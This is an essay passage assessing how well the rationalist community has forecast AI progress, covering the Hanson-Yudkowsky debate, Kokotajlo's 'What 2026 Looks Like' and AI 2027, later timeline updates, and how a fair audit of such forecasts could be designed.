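Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in 2008, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes. Hanson expected gradual change, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky thought a small team might build an AI that quickly became powerful enough to take over the world. Neither attached probabilities and dates to most of his claims, so people have argued ever since about who won.

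Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, complained that Yudkowsky implied he was a better forecaster than Metaculus users without a record to prove it. In the replies, Zack Davis noted that Hanson had wrongly expected AI to learn from a hand-built database of facts well before it could learn from ordinary writing, as language models do. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had done better on how soon AI would arrive and how general it would be. But he thought the idea of nine people taking over the world looked even less plausible than it had in 2008, since leading AI projects now cost billions of dollars.

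Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that small teams could still produce leading systems, as OpenAI had with its early language models. Ten months later Davis counted almost 300 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view. This is a good example of open debate correcting a belief, though it happened only because Habryka's claim was specific enough to be tested against a list of names. Christiano had also excluded Yudkowsky's predictions from before 2002, which he called "insane", from his comparison. Excluding them makes sense for judging the 2008 debate, but it would make any overall record look better than it was.

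#### Kokotajlo and *AI 2027*

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story of how AI might develop year by year. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the story's claims about 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct and 7 wrong. The fully correct share fell from 7 of 9 claims for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on the one before.

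In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through Kokotajlo's essay with him. Kokotajlo had correctly predicted that AI systems would work through problems in long chains of steps, that revenue would soar and that the United States would restrict chip exports to China, though the restrictions came two years earlier than he had written. He had wrongly expected a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate political camps, and he overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories. He said he had been partly lucky with the exact years.

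The record is still impressive for its time. But the essay gave no probabilities, and the person who graded it chose how to divide its story into claims. Nobody graded similar stories by other people, so we cannot say how many of the 19 correct claims a well-informed outsider would also have made.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers during 2027. They later estimated in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted.

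Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts. He also acknowledged his own mistakes.

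| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: best score on a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's yearly rate of revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027*: yearly rate of revenue at the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Todd: best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
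| Todd: chance that AI solves a mathematical problem as famous as the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027 | 7% | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 |

On this evidence, the community has forecast AI better than most people who were asked to. But the evidence comes mostly from a period of unusually fast progress, which members had long tended to expect. That tendency is hard to distinguish from skill until progress slows. In the existential risk tournament, the people who expected rapid change were more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology.

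*AI 2027*'s forecasters have also repeatedly changed their expected dates for advanced AI. The dates moved later during 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier again, with Kokotajlo's estimate for AI that could replace a company's programmers going from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Changing a forecast as evidence comes in is good practice, but a group that has named several dates can always point to the one that turned out to be most accurate.

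### What a fair audit would need

A list of successes and failures cannot settle how good the community's judgement is, because members disagree with one another. For instance, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a wager with Michael Vassar, another well-known rationalist. Whoever won, the community could have claimed that a member was right. People also remember the winner better than the loser, and few members wrote their claims precisely enough for anyone to score them.

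An auditor of the community's record would have to decide who counts as a member, and collect every dated claim from a fixed set of websites before checking which came true. The claims should include subjects the community would rather forget, such as the soundness of its donors. Graders from outside the community should decide the unclear cases without knowing who made each claim.

The auditor would also need a comparison group. Computer science students who have never read LessWrong, along with specialists in each subject, would be a better choice than the general public, because most members are well educated and interested in technology. Everyone should answer the same questions on the same day. The audit should score the members' average forecast as well as each member's, to avoid comparing a crowd with a single expert.

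Finally, a test of this record would need many more questions than people usually cite. Suppose an event really had a 16% chance, as Yudkowsky said, and not 8%. He would gain one bit of evidence in his favour if it happened and lose about 0.13 bits if it did not, for an average gain of only 0.05 bits per question. He would need nearly 90 such independent questions before the evidence favoured him by 20 to 1. Fewer would be needed if people disagreed more sharply on them. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 is a good candidate, because it has a date and many other forecasters expect the same milestone years later.
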